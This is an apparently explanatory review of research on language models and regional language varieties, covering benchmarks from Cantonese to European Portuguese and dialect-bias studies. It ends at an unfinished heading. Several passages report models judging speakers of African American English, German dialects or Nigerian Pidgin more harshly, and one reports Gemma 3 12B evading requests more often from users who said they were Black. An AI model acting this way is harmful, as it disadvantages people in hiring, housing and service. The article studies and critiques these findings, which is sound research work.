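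### What does CantoNLU add?

Many Cantonese words have several meanings, and a reader has to tell from the sentence which one is intended. *CantoNLU* (Min, Ng and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with 41 words that have 109 meanings in total. The test is one of seven tasks in the benchmark, which also covers grammar, sentiment and telling Cantonese from Mandarin.

The tested models were small and of an older type called BERT, which produces representations of text instead of conversational answers. The test used at least two example sentences for each meaning of a word. It hid the word in each sentence and compared the model's representations of the gaps. The model passed if these representations were more similar, on average, when the hidden word had the same meaning than when it had different meanings.

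A model trained on Mandarin passed for 78.9% of the words. Two versions trained further on Cantonese passed for 85.3% and 92.7%, while a model trained only on Cantonese passed for 70.6%. Much of what a model learns from Mandarin evidently transfers to Cantonese sentences.

The test hides the word, so it measures whether a model can infer a meaning from context more than whether it knows the word. It complements RegioZH, where a model sees the expression but may not know its local meaning. The test has only 41 words, so each is worth more than two points. There is no human score for comparison.

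### What can a correct answer hide?

Newer models have made some of these results out of date. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *CantoneseLLM v2* that the largest recent models score close to the maximum on many tests for particular languages and countries. Smaller models still have room to improve. Versions of Qwen3 30B scored only 68% to 69% on the cultural part of HKCanto-Eval, even after further training on Cantonese.

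The same paper gives an example of what multiple-choice scores leave out. Four models solved an arithmetic problem about eggs in Cantonese, and all reached the correct answer of 18 dollars, so a test that checks only the final answer would give them all full marks. But the two smaller models reasoned in Simplified characters, which use 只 both for "only" and for the measure word for eggs. Hong Kong writers use 隻 for the measure word.

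## Do models lag behind native speakers in other languages too?

Models also make mistakes with regional varieties of English, Portuguese, Arabic and other languages, but researchers have rarely given people the same tests. A Swiss German study is an exception, although its human score comes from a single linguist. Without a human score, a model's result shows only the largest lead that people could have. On some tests that lead would be small. The best model correctly interpreted 94% of a set of Persian proverbs, so native speakers could lead it by six points at most.

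### Can models tell nine kinds of English apart?

Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *DialectLLM*, gave 17 models a conversation between a user and an assistant and asked which variety of English it was in. The options were American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. (The team is not the one behind *Culture is Everywhere*, and the project is separate from *DiaLLM*.)

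So that models could not rely on place names or subject matter, Oh and colleagues made nine versions of the same conversations:

1. They collected possible differences from American English. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 suggested words and spellings, and a published atlas of English varieties supplied grammatical features.
2. Linguists and other native speakers rated how common each feature was in their country, from 1 (never used) to 4 (required). A British linguist gave "ring" for "call" a 3, because both are natural in Britain, so the program applied that rule with a probability of 60%.
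3. Language models wrote conversations in American English, each built around a word that varies, such as "umbrella".
4. Models rewrote the conversations in the other eight varieties, changing words and spellings first and then applying the grammar rules one at a time. A final check caught errors such as "aubergine" in Australian conversations, since Australians say "eggplant".

In one example, "we plan to get takeout at the gas station. Are you coming?" becomes "we plan to get takeaway at the servo. Are youse coming?" in Australian English.

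Claude Opus 4.1 identified about 70% of the conversations correctly and Qwen3-8B about 33%. There were nine options, but short conversations often fit several varieties, and any of those answers counts as correct. Random guessing would therefore score 22% to 31%, depending on the length of the conversation. Always answering "British" would score 31% on average, only slightly less than Qwen3-8B.

Canadian English was especially hard. Claude Opus 4.1 labelled 33% of the Canadian conversations correctly and 31% as American, while the largest Qwen3 model labelled 69% as American. Canadian spelling mixes British forms such as "colour" with American forms such as "organize", so a short conversation may contain few clues.

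Native speakers might struggle with these conversations too, but Oh and colleagues did not ask any to identify the varieties. They had people rate features and compare texts. The results therefore show which varieties models confuse, but not whether people confuse them less.

The linguists marked which grammatical features an assistant should use in its own replies, and for some varieties they rejected up to 90% of the features in the atlas. Other native speakers then compared replies that followed this advice with replies that used all the features common among users. They preferred the less dialectal replies in 81% of pairs and the more dialectal ones in 4%. A generation test that gives higher scores for more dialect features may therefore reward replies that speakers of the dialect do not want.

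### What changed with real conversations?

Oh and colleagues also tried texts from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries. They removed texts that named local places or currencies, as well as texts with no dialect features. This test covered six of the nine varieties and only one model, Qwen3-8B, before and after fine-tuning on the artificial conversations:

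| | Artificial conversations | Real texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 91% | 58% |

Fine-tuning raised the score by 58 points on artificial conversations but only 19 on real texts. The model may have learned patterns specific to the program that generated the conversations, which would not help with real texts.

The labels are another possible cause. After fine-tuning, 64% of the model's errors involved confusing a variety with a historically related one, such as British for Australian, compared with 13% before. It labelled 59% of the Irish texts Scottish, often because they contained "wee", which people use in both Ireland and Scotland. Excluding the texts in which "wee" was the only Irish feature raised its accuracy on Irish English from 29% to 59%. Each real text had only one accepted label, so some of these errors may have been reasonable answers,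 as with the tweet that was equally valid in Egyptian and Sudanese Arabic.

The corpus has no American conversations, so the American texts were personal letters, and a model could have identified them by genre. The stronger models were not tested on these texts, so their 70% result applies only to artificial conversations.

### How did a linguist compare with a model on Swiss German?

*Can LLM Agents Identify Spoken Dialects like a Linguist?* (Bystrich, Hamm and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model with a person on the same material. Both had to assign 80 recorded sentences to one of two groups of Swiss German dialects, High Alemannic or Highest Alemannic. Speech recognition software turned each recording into phonetic symbols, and the model received these symbols with a Standard German translation.

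GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, performed at chance level when given only this material. The researchers then built an agent, a program that calls the model several times, with one step for vowels and consonants and another for other dialect features. The model also had notes on how sounds differ between the regions. One of the paper's authors, who has linguistic training, worked from the same transcriptions and notes.

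| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o mini as an agent | 58.0% |
| HuBERT, a speech model fine-tuned on recordings | 66.3% |
| Linguist | 72.5% |

The linguist found enough evidence to decide in 58 of the 80 cases and was right in 47 of them, or 81%. This is not comparable with the agent's 58%, because the agent had to answer every time, even when the sentence contained no useful clue. Bystrich and colleagues counted the linguist's 22 undecided cases as half right, which gives the 72.5% in the table, 14.5 points above the agent.

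This is weak evidence of a general gap. With 80 recordings, the margin of error on the agent's score is about 11 points either way, so even the agent may have done no better than chance. The recordings also include only one speaker per dialect, so all 40 Highest Alemannic sentences come from one person from the canton of Valais.

The comparison also doesn't show what native speakers can do, because the linguist read error-prone transcriptions, while a Swiss listener would normally hear the recording. A newer model might narrow the gap. In a few spot checks, GPT-5 matched the phonetic symbols to the right words almost perfectly, while GPT-4o mini made some of them up.

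### Do models understand local proverbs?

Models did well on Persian proverbs in *MasalBench* (Kalhor and Bahrak, 2026). Each of 1,000 questions contains a short dialogue with a proverb in it and four possible explanations of the proverb. In one, Sara asks about Bahram, who had promised to help find a house. Maryam replies that even if he makes a hundred knives, none of them has a handle, meaning that he makes promises and does not keep them. The wrong options are that he is dangerous, that he starts many tasks without finishing them, and that he is a bad knife-maker.

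All eight models scored above 90%, and DeepSeek V3.1 scored highest with 94.3%. Their mistakes were mostly plausible misreadings, such as the one about unfinished tasks, and they rarely took a proverb literally.

Vietnamese idioms and proverbs appear much harder. In *VIVID* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), eight models explained 1,636 expressions in their own words, and GPT-4.1 rated the explanations from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 2.60, when given three examples. GPT-4o scored 2.46 without examples but 2.04 with them.

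One of the sayings gives advice on judging buffalo by the patches on their coats: "Lang đuôi thì bán, lang trán thì cày" (roughly, "patch on the tail, sell it; patch on the forehead, plough with it"). GPT-4o explained this correctly when given no examples, but when given examples it took "lang" to mean "sweet potato", a meaning the word has in another common phrase.

The difference between the two benchmarks' results doesn't show that models know Persian culture better than Vietnamese culture. Kalhor and Bahrak chose well-known proverbs, put them in a helpful context and supplied the correct explanation as an option. Do and colleagues took expressions from dictionaries and looked for features that models tend to misunderstand. About 46% of these expressions contain uncommon vocabulary and 40% contain rare words of Chinese origin. Many Vietnamese people might not be able to explain them either.

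The "Human Baseline" of 3.47 in *VIVID* is the average rating two native speakers gave GPT-4o's explanations of 200 randomly chosen expressions, not a score for people who took the test. Their ratings were used to check whether GPT-4.1 was a reliable judge, and the average was close to GPT-4.1's 3.49.

Those ratings also don't match the results on the full set, where the same judge gave GPT-4o an average of only 2.46. Chance is very unlikely to move the average of 200 random items by a whole point on this scale, so the expressions, prompts or scoring must have differed. Until someone explains the difference, the absolute scores are hard to interpret.

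### Can a model know a proverb and still fail the test?

An Italian benchmark shows how much the answer options can matter. In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose the exact ending of each of 100 common proverbs. All four endings offered were wrong, so the correct answer was always a fifth option, "None of the other answers".

For example, "A buon intenditor, poche parole" means "To a good listener, few words". The model saw the first half and could choose "singing seals", which sounds similar in Italian, "zero chatter", "many words" or "everything is clear". These are the results for two of the models:

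| | Writes the ending itself | True ending offered | True ending missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 91% | 98% | 86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88% | 75% | 6% |

Llama 4 Maverick had evidently learned most of the proverbs but almost never rejected all the wrong endings. Mensa and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorised patterns than on meaning. However, the most common mistake was choosing the ending with nearly the same meaning, such as "zero chatter". This mistake accounted for 87% of o3's wrong answers. A model that makes it has failed to follow the instruction to be exact, but may still have understood the proverb.

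Some models also reached the right answer and then gave a different one. In 14 of 113 wrong answers, Qwen 3's written reasoning ended with the correct option, but its final answer was another letter.

The benchmark has no human score. Italians who know a proverb would probably notice that its ending is missing from the options, but some might accept a close paraphrase if answering quickly. The result is better evidence that models struggle to reject wrong options than that they know less about Italian culture than Italians do.

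### Can models carry idioms and puns into another language?

Models find it easier to understand an expression than to find its equivalent in another language. In a second task, Kalhor and Bahrak asked which of two English proverbs matched a Persian one. For example, the Persian proverb "Where there is no meat, the beetroot is a champion" corresponds to "In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king". The wrong option was "One man's meat is another man's poison", which shares only the word "meat" with the Persian proverb.

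DeepSeek R1 scored highest, at 79.3%, but guessing would give 50%. This is 59% of the way from chance to a perfect score, compared with 92% for DeepSeek V3.1 on the task about the meaning of proverbs in context. A Persian speaker who knows few English proverbs might also do badly on this task, so a fair human baseline would need people who know both languages well.

Translation makes the task harder still, because the model has to find an equivalent without any options. Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Be My Cheese?*, had seven models translate five English marketing emails into 15 languages, including Cantonese for Hong Kong. Five native speakers of each language, all living in the region, rated the translations from 0 to 3. GPT-5 had the highest average for whole emails, 2.10. Ratings of individual phrases, averaged over all the models, depended strongly on the type:

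| Type of phrase | Average rating out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Holidays | 2.20 |
| Cultural concepts, such as "sweetheart" | 2.19 |
| Idioms | 1.65 |
| Puns | 1.45 |

A Valentine's Day email from a cheese shop had the subject line "Will you brie mine?", a pun on "be mine". Models often translated it as "be my cheese", which is grammatical but loses the pun and the romantic meaning.

The native speakers in this study judged the models' translations, but no human translated the emails for comparison. A professional translator might not do much better with "brie mine", because the pun depends on how two English words sound and would have to be replaced with a new joke. If Van Doren and colleagues had included a professional translation among the models' versions, the ratings would show how much of the difficulty is specific to models.

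The averages for idioms and puns are also based on only four phrases each. The raters agreed least about puns (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31), so people evidently differ on what counts as a good translation of a pun.

### Are some varieties harder than others?

Models can do well on the less common variety of a language. Far more text is available in Brazilian Portuguese than in European Portuguese, and models often slip into the Brazilian variety. Yet on the 800 open-ended questions in *ALBA* (Vieira, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), which tests European Portuguese, GPT-5 scored 91.0 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1.

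Some of the questions test the difference between Brazilian and European Portuguese. One asks the model to rewrite the Brazilian "Valeu, cara. A gente leva ele junto" ("Thanks, man. We'll take him along") in European Portuguese and keep it informal. GPT-5 scored 98.3 on this group of questions, so people could hardly do better. The best of the smaller open models, Gemma 3 12B, scored only 52.8.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as the judge, so it rated its own answers. When checked, the judging method differed from experts' ratings by an average of about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, or about 12 points out of 100. Ratings that are too high and too low partly cancel out in an average, but GPT-5's lead over Gemini is still too small to mean much.

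Results for Spanish are less even. *It's the same but not the same* (Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues, 2025) reports a multiple-choice test of nine models on seven varieties of Spanish. All nine identified the Spanish of Spain best, and only GPT-4o could recognise the differences among the varieties.

A human baseline is hard to choose here. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tests ten models with an expert-curated record of 934 vocabulary items. No speaker is likely to know the local words of all 21 countries, so a model could know more words overall than any one person but fewer Chilean words than most Chileans.

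For Arabic, researchers have mostly compared models' performance in dialects with their performance in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety taught in schools. In *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), 19 open models did substantially worse on questions in dialect than on questions in Modern Standard Arabic. Naming the dialect in the prompt did not consistently help, and how well a model identified a dialect was only moderately related to how well it reasoned in it.

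The gap between two dialects of the same country can be much smaller. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compared a more and a less prestigious variety of Egyptian Arabic and found that models were often only slightly more accurate on the prestigious one. Many of the wrong answers may come from questions that are difficult in any variety.

A model's lower score in a dialect than in the standard language doesn't by itself show that it lags behind native speakers. Egyptians learn school subjects in Modern Standard Arabic, so they might also find exam questions easier in it than in Egyptian Arabic. To show that models lag, researchers would need to give native speakers both versions and find that their scores drop less than the models' scores do.

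*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) did involve people, but their role was to check the scores of an automatic judge. Overlapping labels were also a problem in this study. When models wrote in the Emirati dialect, a language identification program usually labelled the text as Gulf Arabic, which spans several countries.

### How large could the gap with people be?

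*We Politely Insist* (2025) reports scores for both people and models, but it tests manners more than language. It covers taarof, a Persian system of politeness in which people are expected to refuse an offer before accepting it. When a colleague in Iran offered to share lunch, one model politely broke this convention by accepting at once, replying, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." In the part of the test where taarof does not apply, the human results cover only scenarios written in English, so people and models can't be compared in Persian there.

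The table covers the language tests with available scores. Where nobody tested people, the last column gives the largest lead people could have over the models.

| Language | Task | Text type | Best language model | Human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Identify one of nine varieties | Artificial conversations | About 70% (Claude Opus 4.1 and similar models) | None | Unknown, at most about 30 points |
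| Swiss German | Identify one of two dialect groups | Phonetic transcriptions | 58.0% (GPT-4o mini as an agent) | 72.5% (one linguist) | 14.5 points |
| Persian | Choose a proverb's meaning | Short dialogues | 94.3% (DeepSeek V3.1) | None | Unknown, at most 5.7 points |
| Persian and English | Choose an equivalent proverb | Single proverbs | 79.3% (DeepSeek R1) | None | Unknown, at most 20.7 points |
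| Vietnamese | Explain an expression | Idioms and proverbs | 2.60 out of 5 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | None | Unknown, at most 2.40 |
| Italian | Notice that the true ending is missing | Proverbs | 86% (o3) | None | Unknown, at most 14 points |
| European Portuguese | Answer open questions about language | Short questions | 91.0 out of 100 (GPT-5) | None | Unknown, at most 9 points |
| 15 languages | Translate from English | Marketing emails | 2.10 out of 3 (GPT-5) | None | Unknown, at most 0.90 |

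## When does weaker performance on a regional variety become unfair?

Weaker performance on a regional variety becomes unfair when it leaves the people who use that variety worse off. They may get worse service from a product, a model may misrepresent them, or someone may use a model to make worse decisions about them. Tests of recognition and comprehension do not measure these harms directly, so researchers have designed other experiments to look for them.

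### What are the three kinds of harm?

A quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works worse for one group of users than for another. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) looked for this harm in Rufus, Amazon's customer service chatbot. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to prompts in English dialects with less social power, and typing errors widened the gap.

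A representational harm occurs when a group is stereotyped, erased or treated as a deviation from a norm. For example, a Taiwanese student might ask in Traditional characters what a spiky yellow tropical fruit is called, and get the mainland word for pineapple, 菠蘿, instead of the Taiwanese 鳳梨. One such answer does little damage, but a model that did this constantly would present mainland vocabulary as the normal way to write Chinese.

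Worse decisions about people are an allocational harm, because they affect who gets something of value. For example, a model that an employer uses to rank job applicants might place those who write in a dialect lower.

### What does a low recognition score prove?

A low recognition score does not prove any of these harms. A chatbot can mistake a Sudanese customer for an Egyptian one and still answer the question correctly. To show that speakers of one variety get worse service, researchers have to send the same request in two varieties and compare the answers. Low comprehension scores, such as those for Singaporean expressions in RegioZH, are better evidence of harm, because a model that misunderstands a request will usually answer it badly.

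Recognition errors are better evidence of misrepresentation if most of them wrongly assign texts to the same region. Gemma 3 12B labelled nearly all film titles as mainland, which suggests it treats mainland Chinese as the default. Researchers would still need to check which region's words it uses when it writes for people in Hong Kong.

A model that scores poorly at telling two regions apart could still discriminate between them when making decisions. A model can hold information about a text's region that its answers do not reveal, as Qwen3-8B did with film titles, and this information could affect its other judgements. A more direct test of discrimination is to have the model make decisions about people whose texts differ only in dialect.

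### Which region's words do models use?

*Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models for misrepresentation and unfair decisions. Six were trained mainly on English, three mainly on Simplified Chinese and two on Traditional Chinese. The newest was DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

For the first test, Lyu and colleagues collected 110 things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan. A computer mouse, for example, is 鼠标 on the mainland and 滑鼠 in Taiwan. Each prompt gave a definition in Simplified or Traditional characters and asked for the word, and each model answered every prompt 15 times. The correct answer was the mainland word for a Simplified prompt and the Taiwanese word for a Traditional one. The researchers called an answer misaligned if it used the other region's word for the thing, even if the model had converted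 that word to the script of the prompt.

All 11 models used the wrong region's word more often when the prompt was in Traditional characters than when it was in Simplified ones. On average, a model used the wrong word in at least 3 of 15 trials for 37.5 of the 110 terms with Traditional prompts, but for only 4.4 with Simplified prompts. A model could use the Taiwanese word in 12 of the 15 Traditional trials and the term would still count, so the share of wrong answers may be well below the 34% of terms counted.

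The models also differed considerably. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one misaligned answer for 72 terms, while Breeze, a model built for Traditional Chinese, did so for only 16. Breeze was correct about equally often in both scripts, whereas the other ten models did better in Simplified.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 identified the item being defined equally often in Simplified and Traditional characters. They understood the Traditional definitions but often answered with the mainland word, so their weakness was mainly one of representation. Some other models also misunderstood Traditional definitions more often than Simplified ones. Qwen-1.5 correctly named a pineapple when prompted in Simplified characters but called it a papaya when prompted in Traditional ones.

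### Does the training data explain the mainland words?

Lyu and colleagues suspected that the models had seen the mainland words more often in training. The companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers counted the words in nine public text collections: three in Simplified Chinese, five in Traditional Chinese and one in both.

In the Traditional collections, Taiwanese words were far more common than their mainland equivalents for terms that models usually got right. For terms that at least half of the models misaligned, mainland words were much more common relative to the Taiwanese ones. In the Simplified collections, mainland words dominated for both groups. This fits the idea that a model tends to produce the word it has seen most.

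If a mainland word is fairly common in Traditional text, some Taiwanese writers may use it too, so an answer that the audit counts as misaligned may sound acceptable to them. Lyu and colleagues checked that each word was common in its own region, but people there may also use the other region's word.

The audit also treats every prompt in Traditional characters as Taiwanese, although the prompts did not name a region and people in Hong Kong and Macau use Traditional characters too. The usual word for pineapple in Hong Kong is 菠蘿, so a Hong Kong user would consider that answer correct, even though the audit counts it as misaligned. The audit leaves Hong Kong and Macau to future work.

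### Why did most models prefer Taiwanese names?

In the second test, a mock hiring decision, Lyu and colleagues gave each model a shuffled list of ten mainland and ten Taiwanese names, each in its region's script, and asked it to choose the employee whose name suggested the best qualifications. The best response would be to refuse, since names don't indicate ability. An unbiased model that did choose would pick mainland names half the time.

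Most models chose a name, and most chose Taiwanese names more often than mainland ones, whether the prompt was in English, Simplified Chinese or Traditional Chinese. ChatGLM-2, a model from mainland China, always favoured mainland names. Taiwan-LLM also favoured mainland names when the prompt was in Simplified Chinese or English.

Lyu and colleagues tested four possible causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
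|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Match the names by how common they are in each region; compare choices with each name's frequency online | Matching changed little; online frequency had a clear effect only in ChatGLM-2, and a weak one |
| Gender | Include equal numbers of men's and women's names | The preference shrank somewhat, but most models kept it |
| Particular characters | Compare names that differ only in the surname | Models tended to choose the surname they found more probable, and most found Taiwanese surnames more probable |
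| Script | Offer three names, each in both scripts | Most models now preferred the Simplified versions |

The characters in the names seem to matter most. GPT-4o's most frequent choice was 陳俊傑, whose given name means roughly "outstanding talent". The character 俊 ("talented" or "handsome") appears in several of the Taiwanese names but in none of the mainland ones. Explanations from Baichuan-2 and Qwen-1.5 also used words such as "talented" more often for Taiwanese names. The models may therefore have followed the instruction to judge people by what their names suggest. The mainland list included fewer such names, so it is hard to tell whether the choices reflect the names' region or their meaning.

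Lyu and colleagues also count script as a partial cause of the models' preference for Taiwanese names. But if most models prefer the Simplified version of the same name, script should have reduced that preference. The test is also narrow, because all three names were women's. In most models, Traditional characters break into more tokens than Simplified ones, which could affect how a model interprets a name, but the audit does not show that this changed any choices.

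The two tests give opposite results because they measure different things. The vocabulary test depends on which word a model has learned best, and mainland words are more common in the available text. The hiring test depends on what a model associates with the characters in a name. Neither result shows a general preference for the mainland or Taiwan. The hiring result is still a warning to employers, because a small change to the list reversed which group most models favoured.

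### How do models judge speakers of African American English?

Much of the research on unfair treatment concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted an older experiment on human prejudice, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and Standard American English, without mentioning race in the prompts, and compared the models' judgements of the writers. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard counterpart began "I am so happy".

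The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These were also among the top five that people had chosen for African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. All the models' associations were more negative than any that researchers had recorded from people. But when the prompts mentioned African Americans explicitly, the models described them much more positively, and the descriptions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were entirely positive.

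The models also associated speakers of African American English less with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist, than with jobs such as cook or guard. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect.

Harvey and colleagues question part of this evidence. Many of the text pairs consist of a tweet and a crowdworker's translation of it into Standard American English. The crowdworkers were asked to correct punctuation, remove emoticons and expand abbreviations. Some also removed swear words, although they were asked to keep most of them. In over 10% of the pairs, the original contains more swear words than the translation. A model might judge the writer of the original more harshly because the tweet is ruder or less formal, whatever its dialect.

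The criticism casts doubt on the estimated size of the bias but does not explain all the results. Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight features of the dialect separately, including "be" for habitual actions and "finna" for the near future, and each triggered stereotypes. Texts with random errors and texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, did not produce the same pattern.

### Does comparing people side by side make the bias worse?

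Employers usually compare applicants with one another, while Hofmann and colleagues had models judge each text separately. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations. Three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets, with the tweets in each pair presented either separately or together, from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness.

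Bias was measured with Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When the models rated tweets separately, they rated the standard versions as more articulate, with *d* between about 0.59 and 0.69. Most of the gaps grew when the models saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, *d* rose by an average of 52%.

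The pattern may not hold for all models, because several other versions of Llama did not consistently show more bias in direct comparisons. These comparisons also use the tweets that Harvey and colleagues criticise, and a difference in swearing is especially easy to notice when two versions of a tweet are side by side. A lower rating for politeness could reflect that difference, but a lower rating for intelligence is harder to justify.

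### Do models treat speakers of other dialects in the same way?

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) found a similar bias in ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. The researchers paired 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German, with versions in standard German. Each model then wrote profiles of the two writers and made a recommendation, such as which of them should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers.

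The bias score was 1 if the model always made the stereotypical choice, 0 if it did so half the time and −1 if it never did. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education and employment, so it made the stereotypical choice more than 95% of the time. All but three of the 120 combinations of model, trait and prompt type showed significant bias. Within each model family, larger models were usually more biased.

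Bui and colleagues also gave the models standard German texts with errors in about half of the words. The bias against dialect was stronger than the bias against these texts on every trait except friendliness, so unusual spelling alone does not explain it. However, the task forced the models to choose, whereas a real careers adviser could reply that a writing sample does not show which job suits someone. The scores therefore measure which way a model leans when it has to decide, not how often it would make such a recommendation unprompted.

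For Arabic, researchers have measured service more than decisions, and the evidence of harm is weaker. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* compares the prestigious Arabic of Cairo with Sa'idi Arabic, the second most widely spoken dialect in Egypt. Five small models ranked three versions of each sentence by probability: Cairene, Sa'idi and a version with a meaningless form. Four of them ranked the Cairene version first about 80% of the time, although the sentences came from Sa'idi speakers and most versions differed in only one feature. When the Cairene version ranked first, the Sa'idi version ranked second about 90% of the time, so the models had evidently learned the dialect but gave it a lower probability.

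On exam questions, changing several features from Cairene to Sa'idi lowered accuracy by at most about four points, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. The paper also reports that when one feature changed from Cairene to Sa'idi, NileChat, a model trained further on Egyptian Arabic, failed 35% of the questions it had answered correctly in Cairene. The reverse change produced a similar figure, 32%, so most of this effect reflects unstable answers and not a bias against Sa'idi speakers.

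### Is it worse to name a group or to write like its members?

Hofmann and colleagues found that models were more positive when a prompt named African Americans than when it only contained their dialect. Naming a dialect had the opposite effect in the German study, where describing someone as a dialect writer usually produced more bias in the decision task than showing the model a text in dialect. Bui and colleagues suggest that developers have worked to reduce racism and sexism but overlooked dialect bias.

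Kondapally and colleagues found that labelling tweets by dialect had a less consistent effect. It increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model they tested when the tweets appeared together, but reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B when the models rated tweets separately.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) examined the service that users receive. The researchers asked two models to complete 2,219 sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others gave the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Only one model, Gemma 3 12B, ever failed to complete a sentence, and it failed 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were white. This gap almost disappeared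 with the dialect prompts.

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect bypasses safety filters that a stated identity activates. The details suggest a simpler explanation for much of the effect, which is that the longer introduction used to state an identity confused the model, whatever the identity was. Of the 1,743 failures, only 38 were policy refusals. The rest were other evasive replies, such as requests for the full prompt, which are understandable because each prompt ended mid-sentence. The reported counts imply that these replies made up about 19% of the answers to users who said they were white or Singaporean, compared with 4% for a plain instruction with no personal details.

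The comparison between Black and white users is more reliable, because only one word differed. A Black user who mentioned his race got a usable answer less often, which is a quality-of-service harm. It is less clear that the dialect users were worse off. Their answers were slightly more negative, but in one example the more negative answer said plainly that a politician had gone to prison, while other users read only about "legal trouble". The dialect prompts were also artificial ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") and may not represent how people write to a chatbot.

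### Do models correct people's dialect?

A model that continues or edits a text can replace the writer's dialect with the standard language. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests six open models on 17,479 tweets in African American English, each with a standard version written by Google's Gemini. The researchers split each tweet in two and compared possible endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, the ending could be "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room".

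All six models assigned higher probability to the standard endings, even after an opening in dialect. This does not necessarily show a bias against the dialect, because people wrote the dialect endings while Gemini wrote the standard ones, and machine-written text is often easier for language models to predict. The researchers also had Gemini translate the standard versions back into African American English. Comparing those endings with the standard ones would help to separate the effect of dialect from the effect of machine authorship.

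The results were less uniform when the models chose between the endings explicitly. Phi-4 chose the standard ending 60% of the time after a dialect opening, and DeepSeek-R1 chose the two endings about equally often. Gemma 3 27B chose the dialect ending 63% of the time, but only 43% in a later test on 2,000 of the pairs. A drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the paper does not explain it.

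The dialect also affected how models interpreted the tweets. When asked whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral, they gave different answers for its dialect and standard versions in 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these changes had other causes, because Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1 often also gave different answers for two dialect versions of the same tweet. When a model gave both dialect versions the same label, it still labelled the standard version differently in 13% to 48% of cases. A company that used such a model to sort customer complaints could therefore misjudge how dissatisfied some customers were.

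### Should models get better at recognising where people come from?

Better recognition helps a model serve people. The model cannot give a Hong Kong user the local word for "taxi" unless it has or asks for the user's location, and the audit of Chinese terms shows the effect of relying on a default instead. A model that recognises a regional expression is also less likely to misread it as a mistake.

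The main argument against making models better at recognising dialects is that it would also make linguistic profiling easier, which means judging people by how they speak rather than what they say. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a 1999 experiment in which one man phoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, he got fewer appointments when he spoke African American or Chicano English than when he spoke Standard American English. A model could profile every applicant this way at very low cost, and the applicants might never find out.

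Abdullah and Orji tested whether models have learned the associations that would lead to such decisions. They gave ten models 260 statements in four varieties of English and measured the probability each model assigned to certain adjectives for a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Nigerian Pidgin made negative adjectives for a tenant about 20% more probable than Standard American English did. For a neighbour, it made "foreign" 135% more probable. Nigerian Standard English, a more prestigious variety from the same country, made positive adjectives for a tenant more probable, so nationality alone does not explain the results.

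The measurements do not show that a model would reject a Nigerian tenant. Nigerian Pidgin also raised the probability of many positive adjectives, including "reliable", which rose more than "unreliable". The overall effects were only modestly larger than those of irrelevant details, such as whether a person likes red or blue. "Foreign" is the clearest example of how recognition can lead to profiling, because a model can correctly connect Pidgin with Nigeria and then use that against a prospective tenant.

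Making models worse at recognition would not reliably prevent this. In the studies of African American English, models judged people by their dialect even though nobody had asked where the writers came from. Limiting what a model does with the information is more promising. Developers can test directly whether a model uses a person's region to choose a tenant, which is very different from using it to choose between two words for "taxi". They can also have the model ask which regional variety a user wants instead of guessing.

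### Can a benchmark reinforce stereotypes?

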